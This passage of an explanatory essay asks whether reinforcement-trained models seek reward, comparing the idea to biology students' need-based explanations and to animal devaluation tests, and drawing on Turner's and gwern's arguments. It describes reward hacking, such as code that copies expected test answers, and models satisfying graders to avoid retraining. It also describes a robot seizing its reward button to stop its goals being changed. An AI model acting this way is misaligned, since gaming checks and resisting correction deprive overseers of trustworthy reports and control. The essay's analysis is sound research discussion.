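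These quotations show the wording people encounter, but not how many people take it literally. Ringer presented the dog-and-biscuit story as the usual explanation for lay people, and Turner wrote that many people seem to expect very capable systems to optimize reward, but both were giving their impressions. To measure the belief, researchers would have to ask people questions whose answers depend on how they interpret the wording. They could ask what a chatbot will do if its makers stop scoring its answers without changing its weights. People who think of reward as a kind of wage might expect it to stop trying. On the reinforcement account, it would behave as before because its weights are the same.

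### Shorthand or mistaken belief?

The obvious defense of the experts is that they are using harmless shorthand, like engineers who say that water "wants" to run downhill. Turner quotes a version of this defense from Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who said that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if these agents made plans to maximize future reward.

Turner replies that in many cases the talk reflects an incorrect belief, and cites himself as an example: "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it." This is good evidence that an expert can hold the belief even after advanced study, but weak evidence about how many experts do, since it is one person's recollection.

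Reinforcement learning theory may encourage the mistake. Turner discusses value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation the agent could be in. It repeatedly updates each value from those of the situations that can follow it. A large reward first raises the values of the situations just before it, then of those one step further back, and so on. Under certain conditions, this provably leads to a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Someone who has worked through such proofs could easily conclude that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

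Turner argues that the conditions don't hold in practice. If they did, people would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine, because the drug is very rewarding and its value would have spread back to wherever they were. But people can decline to try a drug, and a robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself. Even where a proof does apply, it guarantees only a policy that earns the most reward. As the can-collecting robot shows, such a policy may be two lines long and contain no aim at all.

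Both sides of this dispute can be right about different people, and often the dispute doesn't matter. An engineer can say "the agent maximizes reward" while adjusting the step size without causing any problem. But someone who concludes from the same sentence that the agent will try to seize its reward button has moved from the second reading to the third, and needs an argument for that move.

### Where the word came from

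Part of the difficulty is that the vocabulary comes from experiments on animals. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, pulling a string, with food in view outside. A cat clawed around until it hit the string by chance, and over repeated trials its escape time might fall from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike's law of effect, in its 1911 form, says that a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation, and so more likely to recur there. This strengthening of a connection is very close to the reinforcement account, but the law also refers to the cat's satisfaction, and a network may have nothing like that.

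The term "reinforcement" entered the study of animal learning with a 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on reflexes. B. F. Skinner later emphasized selection by consequences, in which an animal does various things and what follows makes some of them more frequent. Skinner and colleagues taught a pigeon to bowl this way, at first reinforcing it for just looking at the ball.

Other psychologists showed that this explanation was incomplete for animals. In a 1929 experiment, rats explored a maze with no food in it and seemed to learn little. When the experimenter put food at the end, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. Edward Tolman concluded that such rats had learned the layout and used it once there was food to reach. So food can change an animal and can also be something the animal seeks, and the word "reward" suited both roles.

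Computer scientists took words such as "reward" from the study of animals and applied them to machines. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system" that filled gaps in its instructions at random. A pain signal canceled the tentative entries and a pleasure signal made them permanent, so "pleasure" was just the name of the signal to keep a change. Reward in today's programs is a similar signal, a number that can be positive, zero, or negative. In everyday speech a reward is something worth having, such as money for finding a lost cat, but the can-collecting robot gets a reward of minus three when its battery runs flat. This difference is one reason some researchers would like a different word.

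## Is the incentive account a need-based explanation?

Biology teachers have long struggled with a mistake that sounds much like the incentive account. When they ask why an animal has some useful trait, many students reply that the animal needed it. This is a need-based explanation, which treats a change as caused by the need or wish it serves. The classic example is that giraffes grew long necks because they needed leaves from tall trees.

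*Do Students See the “Selection” in Organic Evolution?* (Bardapurkar, 2008) collects examples from earlier studies. One student said of cheetahs that "they needed to run faster to catch food so it happened." A 16-year-old said that the arctic fox must have been cold when its fur was shorter, so "it knew that it had to change, really." The cheetah answer treats a need as a cause, and the fox answer also has the animal more or less decide to evolve.

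### How common the mistake is

Bishop and Anderson (1990), in *Student conceptions of natural selection and its role in evolution*, gave college students anonymous, ungraded tests before and after a biology course for non-majors. Most students attributed changes in traits to need. They saw no role for differences among members of a species, and they thought a trait changed gradually in every member at once. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, reports that of the 110 students, between 0% and 5% understood how new traits arise and survive, 16% to 31% understood the role of variation, and 0% to 17% understood that evolution changes the proportion of a population that has a trait.

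In a much larger study, *Using Item Response Theory to Conduct a Distracter Analysis*, Battisti, Hanegan and colleagues (2010) examined which wrong answers attract which students. They analyzed answers from 1,192 students in an introductory course, again for non-biologists. The students took the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection, a set of 20 multiple-choice questions about animals such as finches and lizards. Its designers wrote each wrong answer to express a common misunderstanding. Students took it alongside their last exam of the semester, after lectures and reading on the subject. They earned extra credit just for finishing, so some may have answered at random, though the statistical model allowed for guessing.

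The model estimates how likely a student at each level of overall understanding is to choose each answer. Its scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For a question about where differences in lizards' body size came from, the correct answer was random genetic changes together with the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Students between 40 and 50 were especially drawn to a different answer, that the lizards "needed to change in order to survive, so beneficial new traits developed". The correct answer was the most popular choice only among students above 55. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten students scored above 55.

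In two of the three wrong answers to a question about how finches became separate species, the birds developed the beaks they needed. A student in the middle of the range had a roughly 70% chance of choosing one of those two answers.

The lizard question also offered the answer that the lizards "wanted to become different in size", which appealed mostly to the students who understood least. *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students* (Battisti, 2004), an earlier thesis about 1,192 students, had grouped needing and wanting together as the explanation that average students preferred, but the later analysis separates them. The incentive account is about wanting, so it most resembles the biology answer that even average students tended to reject.

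Some of these students may have been using "need" as shorthand, much as an engineer might say that an agent "wants" reward. Tamir and Zohar interviewed 28 high-school students to find out, and Bardapurkar reviews their results. Many of the students could recognize human-sounding language about plants as a figure of speech, but 62% believed that animals really wish, try and strive, and only three of the 28 gave purely mechanical explanations. The interviewers also asked whether a tree that normally sheds its leaves would still shed them in a greenhouse, where shedding no longer helps. About 70% gave answers based on purpose, such as that the tree might have to shed to complete its life cycle. So most of these students were not using the language of purpose only as shorthand.

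### What goes wrong in a need-based explanation

Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, describes a beetle population in a brown habitat that once had both green and brown beetles and, some generations later, has only brown ones. Birds ate the green beetles, which were easier to see, and the brown ones survived and had offspring. Saying that the green beetles turned brown in order to hide from the birds would be a need-based explanation, and it would be wrong.

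The need-based version treats the need as a cause. But the green beetles needed camouflage just as badly while the birds were eating them, and needing it didn't help them. Animals often need things they never get, and whole species have died out for lack of them.

The need-based explanation also leaves out variation and failure. The correct explanation works only if some beetles were already brown and the green ones did worse. In the need-based version, no beetle has to die, because they all improve together.

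In a need-based explanation, the change also suits the need as soon as it appears. Gregory explains that adaptation takes two steps. First, mutations, which are chance errors in copying genes, produce new traits. The likelihood of a mutation doesn't depend on whether it will be useful, and most mutations make no difference or do harm. Then differences in survival and reproduction make some of the resulting traits more common. Students tend to merge the two steps into one, in which the right trait appears because the animal could use it.

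Even official sources write this way. Gregory quotes a statement on a US National Institutes of Health website that microbes "evolve new mechanisms to resist the antimicrobials by changing their genetic structure." In his corrected version, a few bacteria in a large, varied population happen to have genes that protect them from the drug. The drug kills most of the others, and the survivors' descendants come to make up most of the population.

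### Giraffes and flattery

Now take the sentence "The model wanted reward, so it learned to flatter." Suppose people show a chatbot their poems during training, and a reward model that has learned people's bias toward praise scores the replies. The training program samples eight replies to one poem. Two praise the poem lavishly and score 0.9 each, and the other six give a plain opinion and score 0.5 each.

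The average reward is 0.6. Under the standard GRPO formula, each gushing reply gets a value of about +1.73 and each plain one about −0.58, so the optimizer makes gushing replies more likely and plain ones less likely, even though each plain reply earned a positive reward. After training on many poems, the chatbot flatters most people who show it their work.

The table compares the sentence about the model with the one about the giraffe, on the assumption that long necks were useful because they let giraffes reach high leaves.

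| | "The giraffe needed leaves, so its neck grew" | "The model wanted reward, so it learned to flatter" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause that the sentence names | The need for leaves | The wish for reward |
| What brought about the change | Giraffes with longer necks left more offspring | The optimizer made higher-scoring replies more likely |
| Variation left out | Necks already differed in length | Sampled replies already differed in how much they flattered |
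| Failures left out | Giraffes with shorter necks left fewer offspring | Plain replies scored lower and became less likely |
| How the new trait seems to arrive | As a longer neck, because longer was better | As flattery, because flattery would pay |

The incentive account most resembles a need-based explanation in treating a result as a cause. Both explain a trait by something that came after it, food for the giraffe or a high score for the model. In the training program, a score can affect only later replies, by changing the weights.

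The sentence about the model leaves out sampling, just as the one about the giraffe leaves out variation. If none of the eight replies had gushed and all had scored 0.5, the update would have been zero, however highly the grader would have scored a compliment. Verma's failed run, in which every attempt scored zero, is the counterpart of the green beetles. If a need for reward could produce a change by itself, that run should have changed the model more than most, but the model learned nothing from it.

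### Where training differs from evolution

Nobody seems to have published this comparison between the incentive account and the biology students' mistake, so it is an analogy, not an established diagnosis. Ringer's story about breeding dogs comes close, but Ringer uses it to criticize the biscuit story, not the way students reason about evolution. Yudkowsky and Turner made a separate point when they noted that evolution did not produce people who aim to spread their genes.

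The nearest relative in the scientific literature is about living things. Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, criticizes theories that explain learning by an innate tendency to seek information, because they leave the tendency itself unexplained. Borgstede instead treats learning within one animal as a kind of selection. Imagine an animal that divides its time between two food patches and varies the division a little from one outing to the next. Divisions that bring in more food become more typical. In symbols:

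w Δb = β Cov(p, b) + δ

Here b is the time the animal spends on an activity, Δb is the change in its average, and p is the food or other reinforcer it gets. Cov(p, b) is the covariance of p and b over many outings. The animal's evolutionary fitness is w, β measures how well the reinforcer predicts w, and δ covers every influence other than selection. Borgstede shows that an animal whose behavior changes in this way will act as if it sought information, whether or not it has a tendency to seek it.

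The formula resembles the one for policy gradients, in which the learning signal is also a covariance, between the reward and the gradient. Both depend on variation. If an animal divided its time identically on every outing, the covariance would be zero and selection could not change its behavior, just as a group of eight equal scores can't change a network's. But Borgstede's mathematical result about organisms shows only that learning doesn't require the tendency, and an animal might still have it. Similarly, the reinforcement account doesn't rule out that a network wants reward.

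Borgstede's approach helps with the obvious objection that evolution changes a population while training changes one network. Bardapurkar distinguishes causes that transform individuals from selection, which preserves and accumulates some individuals out of many. Students go wrong by mistaking selection for transformation. But training does transform an individual. The network changes step by step and keeps its changes, and every copy of the finished model has them too. The idea that individuals gradually improve and pass on their improvements, which is mistaken about finches, is therefore more or less right about networks.

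The replies form a kind of population, since training changes the proportion that flatter. But a beetle population turns brown because brown beetles survive and have offspring, and one beetle's survival doesn't change another's color. Replies have no offspring, and the program changes weights that all of them share, so it can also alter replies to poems that nobody has shown the network yet.

Gradients also differ from mutations in having a direction. Each change in the weights is suited to the scores in the latest batch, so a student's picture of directed change is partly correct here. Chance enters earlier, when the program picks the tokens. The grader hasn't scored the batch yet, so those scores can't influence which replies turn up, although scores from earlier batches have already shifted the odds. A calculation outside the network directs the update, and it would give the same result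 whatever the network wanted.

Evolution had no designer, but the people who train a language model choose the grader and can hold it fixed. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that this difference matters. Evolution kept changing which traits it selected for, whereas people training a program to classify pictures would select for the same thing throughout, so trained systems should be more likely than evolved animals to do what they were selected for. The argument assumes that the makers' criterion captures what they wanted. The reward model in the poem example could stay the same throughout training and still reward flattery.

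The most important difference is that a capable model can represent reward and act on the idea, which could affect its training. A giraffe may well want leaves and stretch to reach them, but stretching doesn't alter the genes it passes on. If a model already cares about pleasing its grader and flatters for that reason, a high score can strengthen both the motive and the flattery. In that case, "it wanted reward, so it learned to flatter" would be a fair, if incomplete, description. We accept the same kind of explanation when we say that Maria learned Spanish because she wanted a better job.

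Training might even build such a mechanism. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses a network that has learned to switch to a different choice after five failures in a row. Five failures might be just enough evidence that its circumstances have changed. The training algorithm contains no model of the environment, but the network would have learned one and would be using it to get more reward. This requires a network that can detect its own failures as they happen. A chatbot that writes one answer and never receives the score can't do that, so the example shows what is possible but doesn't show that ordinary chatbots work this way.

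### When an effect can explain a habit

One could conclude from all this that nobody should ever explain a trait by what it achieves. Kampourakis argues that this would be going too far. "We have a heart in order to pump blood" can be a perfectly good explanation. Hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and that is why hearts became universal. The effect of earlier hearts is part of the cause of ours. What matters is the history behind the words "in order to", and Kampourakis separates three possible histories:

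- Somebody designed the thing to have the effect. This is the right explanation for an airplane's wings and the wrong one for an eagle's.
- The thing has the feature because it needed or intended to have it. Kampourakis accepts this for neither organisms nor artifacts.
- Earlier versions had the effect, it gave them an advantage, and selection preserved the feature for that reason. This is the right explanation for an eagle's wings.

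A trained model is unusual because both the design history and the selection history can apply to it. If developers wanted polite answers and chose a grader that favored them, the model is polite both because they designed it to be and because polite replies scored well. If the model flatters and nobody wanted it to, only the selection history explains the flattery. "It flatters because the grader rewarded flattery" is a sound explanation of that kind. Strictly speaking, the selection is among replies, but the same reasoning applies because the effect of earlier flattering replies made later ones more common.

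Even if the incentive account is sound in form, it is true only if the sampled replies differed in how much they flattered, the flattering ones tended to score higher, and the updates therefore made flattery more common. If the model already flattered just as much after pretraining, the reward didn't create the habit. OpenAI checked for this kind of link between a habit and its scores when it investigated the goblins.

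Kampourakis also reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's objection that competing versions of a trait usually have the same function, so the function can't explain why one version won. We have to look at how well each version worked. The incentive account has the same weakness. Plain opinions and gushing praise can both earn reward, so a wish for reward can't by itself explain why the model ended up gushing. We also need to know which replies the program sampled and how the grader scored them. From that we can predict that flattery will spread, and the wish adds nothing to the prediction. The two-number network from earlier would come to prefer flattery in the same way if one of its two answers were a compliment.

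Kampourakis replies to such doubts that an effect can explain a trait if the effect made a difference through a process that follows a predictable pattern. Flattery meets this condition because it should become rarer if the developers switched to a grader that preferred candor and continued the training, provided the model still sometimes gave candid replies.

As a general answer to why training changes networks, the incentive account shares the most important parts of the students' mistake. It treats a wish as the cause of the change and leaves out the differing attempts that the optimizer works on. The comparison is weaker for the students' idea that changes arrive already suited to the need, because gradients are directed. Their idea that individuals change and keep their changes is correct for networks.

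"It flatters because it wanted reward" could be true of a particular model, as an ordinary statement about its motives. But the flattery alone can't support that claim, because a model with no idea of reward could have learned to flatter in the same training. Supporting the claim requires separate evidence that the model has some notion of what its grader rewards and chooses its words accordingly.

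## What it would mean for a system to want reward

To show that a model flatters because it wants reward, researchers first need to define wanting reward. They have used two definitions, and some systems meet only one of them.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. This definition depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent needs no idea of reward and no internal search for it. Højmark and colleagues instead call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn reward. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. Reward-seeking also varies with the situation, so a model might think about graders while it repairs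 software but not in ordinary chat.

A model can be reward-seeking without being a reward optimizer. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact one-line form called a comprehension, and the program works equally well either way. Suppose a coding model uses whichever form it predicts the grader will score higher. To that extent, it is reward-seeking. But if it reliably submits a working program that a faulty grader will score 0 over a broken one that the same grader will score 1, it isn't a reward optimizer.

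The reverse is possible too. A simple cleaning robot might bump into its own reward button while exploring. The updates would make pressing the button more likely, until the robot pressed it all day instead of cleaning. Its choices would fit Turner's definition, at least in that room, but it would have no beliefs about a grader.

Turner later set stricter conditions for a public prediction on whether a reward optimizer will emerge. The system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across a wide range of tasks. It would have to learn this through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being instructed or shown how to do it. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with the code that computes it. The coding model in the example would not meet the first or third condition.

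### Scoring well by an unintended route

Specification gaming means scoring well by an unintended route, whatever the motive. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going in circles and crashing into targets for points, never finishing the race. This was specification gaming but not reward-seeking, because the agent had no notion of a grader.

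A language model that copies the expected test answers into its code is harder to judge. It may do this out of a habit that earned reward on earlier tests, because it thinks the user only wants the tests to pass, or because it believes the grader checks only whether the tests pass. The code could be identical in all three cases, but the model is seeking reward only in the third.

Reward-seeking can also occur without specification gaming. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that cares only about the grader will do what they want. Turner blames some of the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which researchers have used since 2016 both for pursuing the reward signal itself and for finding an unintended solution.

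### Reward as an end and as a means

A model might pursue reward for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call a terminal motive, or for something that reward brings, which they call an instrumental motive. A model with an instrumental motive might satisfy the grader so that its developers won't retrain it. Their definition deliberately covers both, because models with either motive act on their beliefs about the grader whenever one is present. Turner's test of choices doesn't separate the two motives, since a model that wants to avoid retraining may well choose reward over the task. Turner's original claim covered only agents that value reward "intrinsically and primarily".

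The difference would appear if reward had no further consequences. Suppose developers convince a model that they will score one more batch of its answers and then delete the scores unread. The model still has a reason to earn a high score if it values the score itself, but not if it only wanted to avoid retraining. Similarly, a course whose grades appear on no transcript could help show whether a student works for the grades themselves or for what they lead to.

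### The devaluation test

Psychologists faced a related problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be after the food, or the food may have strengthened a habit of pressing. As long as the rat keeps getting and eating the food, both explanations predict the same behavior. In a devaluation test, researchers distinguish them by making the food worthless to the rat and checking whether it still presses.

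Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught some of the rats to dislike the earned food and the others to dislike the free food, by pairing eating it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got anything for it, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. Later checks showed that the two dislikes were about equally strong.

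The lever delivered nothing in the final stage. If it had delivered the nasty food, the rats could have learned to stop pressing from the new bad experiences, much as an update makes a low-scoring action less likely. Without any food, they had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, takes such results as clear evidence that the food did more than strengthen the response. But sometimes the food only strengthens the response. After longer training, rats may keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat. Bouton calls this a habit, an action that the surroundings trigger without the rat thinking of the food.

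The amount of reward doesn't determine whether an animal acts out of habit or to get the reward. When rats can press a lever freely throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. Bouton's group instead rewarded pressing only during 30-second tones. After roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the food had become disgusting, so they were still pressing to get it. The group then compared rats that could earn food in every tone with rats that could earn it in only half of them, giving both the same number of rewarded presses. Only the rats that could earn food in every tone formed a habit. Bouton suspects that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result becomes predictable. Since rats with the same number of rewards can differ in this way, we probably can't tell what a network pursues from its training scores.

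A rat can also fail the test even if it acts on a desire for the outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend the strict standard that an animal's action is intentional only if experiments show that it rests on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. But they warn against concluding too quickly that an animal fails this standard. Making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes its behavior toward sugar water only if it has already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Without that experience, the rat would seem not to care about the outcome, even though the experimenter had not changed what the outcome was worth to it.

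Balleine and colleagues even found different results for two steps of the same task. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After a single illness, they performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness performed the first action less often too.

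Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to run the devaluation test on an AI agent built from a language model. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. Finally, they would test the agent without feedback.

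They also warn that the agent's behavior alone would prove little. A language model was trained on text about habits, so it might behave as that text describes. One of their checks is to describe the training to a copy of the model that never went through it and see whether the copy behaves the same way. Another is to disable the pathway from cue to response inside the network, if researchers can find one.

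### The pizza and the trash robot

Turner uses two thought experiments to argue against expecting trained systems to seek reward. In one, you go for pizza with friends after work. A bite releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the shop is nearby or lifting a slice to your mouth. Because none of these was about reward, you become more inclined to get pizza but not to seek reward. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the bite would strengthen that thought, and you would act for the sake of reward more often.

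The devaluation test is easy to apply here, though Turner doesn't do so. Suppose pizza made you violently ill last week. If you order a slice as usual and then can't bring yourself to eat it, ordering was a habit. If you stay home, you had been going for the pizza. If you still go but order a salad, you had been going for the company.

This version can't distinguish wanting pizza from wanting reward, because the illness spoiled both. Distinguishing them would require a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. That guess is awkward because Turner's own example of a reward optimizer prefers receiving reward without eating pizza. Turner concludes that people usually have a weak desire for pleasure, but doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's learning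 signal. A single choice about pizza is also far from a reliable preference for reward.

In the other thought experiment, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Later the robot works out that the button produces reward. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button. Past rewards strengthened its thoughts about trash, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button more. A robot that cares about putting trash away would want to avoid that, because it would end up neglecting the trash. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the argument, added that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its goals, rather than to get reward.

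We could learn more about what the robot wants by disconnecting the button, or by cutting a hole in the can so that the trash falls back onto the floor. The table covers the case where the robot understands each change, its weights stay fixed, and the trainer still presses the button for every piece of trash that goes into the leaking can.

| What drives the robot | Button disconnected, can intact | Button working, can leaking |
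|---|---|---|
| A habit of putting trash in the can | Continues | Continues |
| A desire for a clean room | Continues | Stops |
| A desire for reward | Stops | Continues |

Disconnecting the button would therefore show whether the robot wants reward, but not whether a robot that keeps cleaning does so from habit or because it wants a clean room. The test also works only if the robot knows about the change. Quietly ceasing to score a chatbot's answers would reveal nothing about what it pursues, because the chatbot couldn't know that the scoring had stopped. Højmark and colleagues' experiments closely resemble the devaluation test, since they change what a model believes its grader rewards.

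### Systems that use reward to choose

Turner's robot can put trash away without estimating any reward. Some other systems do use reward, or a prediction of it, when they choose what to do.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, maximizes expected reward by definition. At each step it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No real computer could carry out this calculation. If AIXI learned that putting trash in the can no longer earned reward, it would stop, unless it expected doing so to increase its reward in some other way. Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward and would take control of its reward if it could, but denies that real training leads toward anything like AIXI.

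MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, plans its moves using a learned model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the reward for a move, the value of the resulting position (the total reward it expects from there onward), and which moves to consider next. Before each move, MuZero runs simulations in this model, 50 for Atari video games and 800 for board games. Researchers call methods that plan this way "model-based" and methods without such a model "model-free".

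Leaving out the averaging over many simulations, MuZero's estimate for a sequence of two moves is:

estimate = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards for the two moves, v is the predicted value of the position they lead to, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later reward count for less. If γ is 0.9, two moves with no immediate reward that lead to a position worth 5 have a total value of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Two moves with rewards of 2 and 1 that lead to a position worth 1 have a total value of 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71. MuZero would therefore favor the two moves with no immediate reward.

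Ringer suggested that MuZero's planning wants a high value, not high reward. A commenter replied that if predicted rewards also entered the calculation, it would be fair to say the system as a whole wants reward, but couldn't remember whether they did. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the search does use them. It predicts a reward at each new step and returns an average of cumulative reward. The distinction between wanting value and wanting reward is a fine one anyway, because the value is itself a prediction of reward.

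Still, MuZero plans with predictions learned from past rewards, and these can be out of date. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a test, much like devaluation, that shows how much this matters. An agent first learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and one worth 2, so it heads for the 4. The researchers then cut the 4 to 1 and let the agent discover this only from a small area around that end point. When they put the agent back in the middle, an ideal planner would head straight for the 2.

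In a simple grid world, a basic planner switched at once, while a model-free method needed more training. The researchers tested MuZero on a harder version, in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. They measured the delay in training steps, weighting each step by how often the agent still failed to reach the better end point. MuZero's delay was about 2,200 steps at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for a model-free method. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested two other modern planners and found that both adapted poorly. A system that plans with predicted reward can therefore still act out of habit for a while, as a rat can.

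Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero also played Atari games well without planning, when it chose moves from its policy network alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of planning by the end of training.

Decision transformers use reward differently. Developers train them on recorded attempts, each labeled with the total reward that followed. The user then supplies a desired total, and the network produces the kind of actions that went with similar totals in the records. If the user asks for a low score, a well-trained network should play badly. Reward is an input here, but the network doesn't prefer more of it. Ringer reasonably classed these systems with models that generate text or pictures on request, not with systems that want reward.

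People don't fit neatly into any of these classes. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an influential theory that the brain has both a model-based system for pursuing goals and a model-free system for habits. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that newer accounts attribute habits to repetition instead of model-free learning. Habits are also hard to create in experiments. Schulz and Scheuber report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce them in healthy people through very long training, and failed each time.

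Some people value pleasure above almost everything else, but others give their lives for someone they love. Many say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which would give them a lifetime of wonderful but unreal experiences.

### How much does the reinforcement account cover?

The pseudonymous writer gwern objects that Turner's argument has so many exceptions that it covers only a narrow class of algorithms and leaves out the ones that matter most. Gwern argues that researchers in the 1990s already expected advanced AI to plan with a model of the world, and that a highly capable system is bound to plan, reason and search. Turner has since stated the scope more prominently, in a 2023 note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE (Williams's 1992 rule). Turner expects similar conclusions to hold for many model-based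 systems, depending on how much of their computation is search at the time they choose an action.

Turner and gwern disagree about whether AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero that learned from wins and losses, seeks reward. In gwern's view it does, because with enough search it corrects its network's mistaken judgments and gets ever closer to the best achievable result. When it is ahead, it will give up pieces to make the win safer, as we would expect if only winning earns reward. Turner replies that a system whose judgments come from past rewards may instead care about something that accompanied reward, such as winning.

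AlphaZero's sacrifices show that it isn't simply after pieces, but they can't show whether it wants the win or the +1 that always came with it. The dispute is partly about words. For gwern, it is enough that the system keeps getting better at earning reward, while Turner asks whether it would choose reward over the thing that used to earn it.

gwern also argues that a training method's limits don't carry over to the network it trains. Evolution can't plan, but it produced people who can. The network that switches after five failures in a row comes from the same discussion, where gwern compares it with a simpler one. Both learn by REINFORCE to choose between two options, of which only the left one pays. The simpler network receives no input, while the other receives a record of its past rewards. Training then stops, and the right option starts to pay instead. The simpler network goes on choosing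 left forever, like a rat with a habit. The network with the record switches after a few failures, though its weights haven't changed. If its input had also included which option paid, it could have learned to switch without failing at all.

This is a good objection to any claim that policy gradients can't produce a network that pursues reward. It doesn't show that they usually produce one, because the second network had the information it needed and a task that favored using it.

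Reinforcement learning on today's language models mostly uses policy gradients, so it falls within Turner's stated scope. But commenters have disagreed about whether to call the models themselves model-free. gwern considers them model-based even before any reinforcement learning, while another commenter calls them model-free in Turner's sense. Both can be right, because "model-free" can describe the training method and "model-based" can describe what the trained network does. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

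A language model's job partly determines how closely it resembles either of gwern's networks. A chatbot that writes a single answer can act only on what it already believes about graders. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the failures gets something close to a score in its input, perhaps many times in one episode, and can change its approach in response without any change to its weights. It may do this to make the program work or to satisfy the grader, and we can't tell which from the training method.

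Developers can also add a search for high reward outside the model. For example, they can have the model write several answers, use a reward model to score them, and send the user only the highest-scoring one. The whole system then selects answers for their predicted reward, even if the language model that wrote them does not seek reward.

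## Does selecting for reward produce a model that seeks it?

gwern's network with a record of its past rewards shows that policy gradients can produce something that pursues reward. The main reason to expect that they usually will is an argument about selection, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training favors whatever scores well.
2. A model that seeks reward scores well.
3. Training can reach such a model.
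4. Therefore, training will tend to produce a model that seeks reward.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Suppose a company promotes whoever sells the most, and greedy people sell a lot. The company may still promote mostly people who enjoy talking to strangers, because they sell a lot too. We would also need to know that reward-seeking models score higher than the alternatives, or that training produces them more easily.

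### Fitness without fitness maximizers

Turner's shortest objection is that the same argument would predict that people care mainly about spreading their genes. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. But people use contraception. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and hardly any men do. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.

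Some people dispute that evolution selected for fitness. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (also titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*) calls that description a technically incorrect shorthand. On this view, evolution selected for particular traits, such as thick fur in a cold climate, and fitness measures how strongly it did so. If that is right, humans are a poor example of selection missing its target. But the correction doesn't support the claim that selecting for reward produces a model that seeks it, because we can describe reward in the same way. In the policy gradient formula, reward helps set the size of an update, and the update strengthens particular behavior.

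Human evolution shows that selection does not always produce an agent that pursues what was selected for. It is weaker evidence against the claim that training tends to produce such an agent. For nearly all of human evolution, nobody had the idea of a gene, so nobody could try to spread their genes, and selection could not favor people who tried. A language model, however, is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

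### Everything that goes with reward

Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that likes red things will all earn the same score, so selecting by score does not favor the first.

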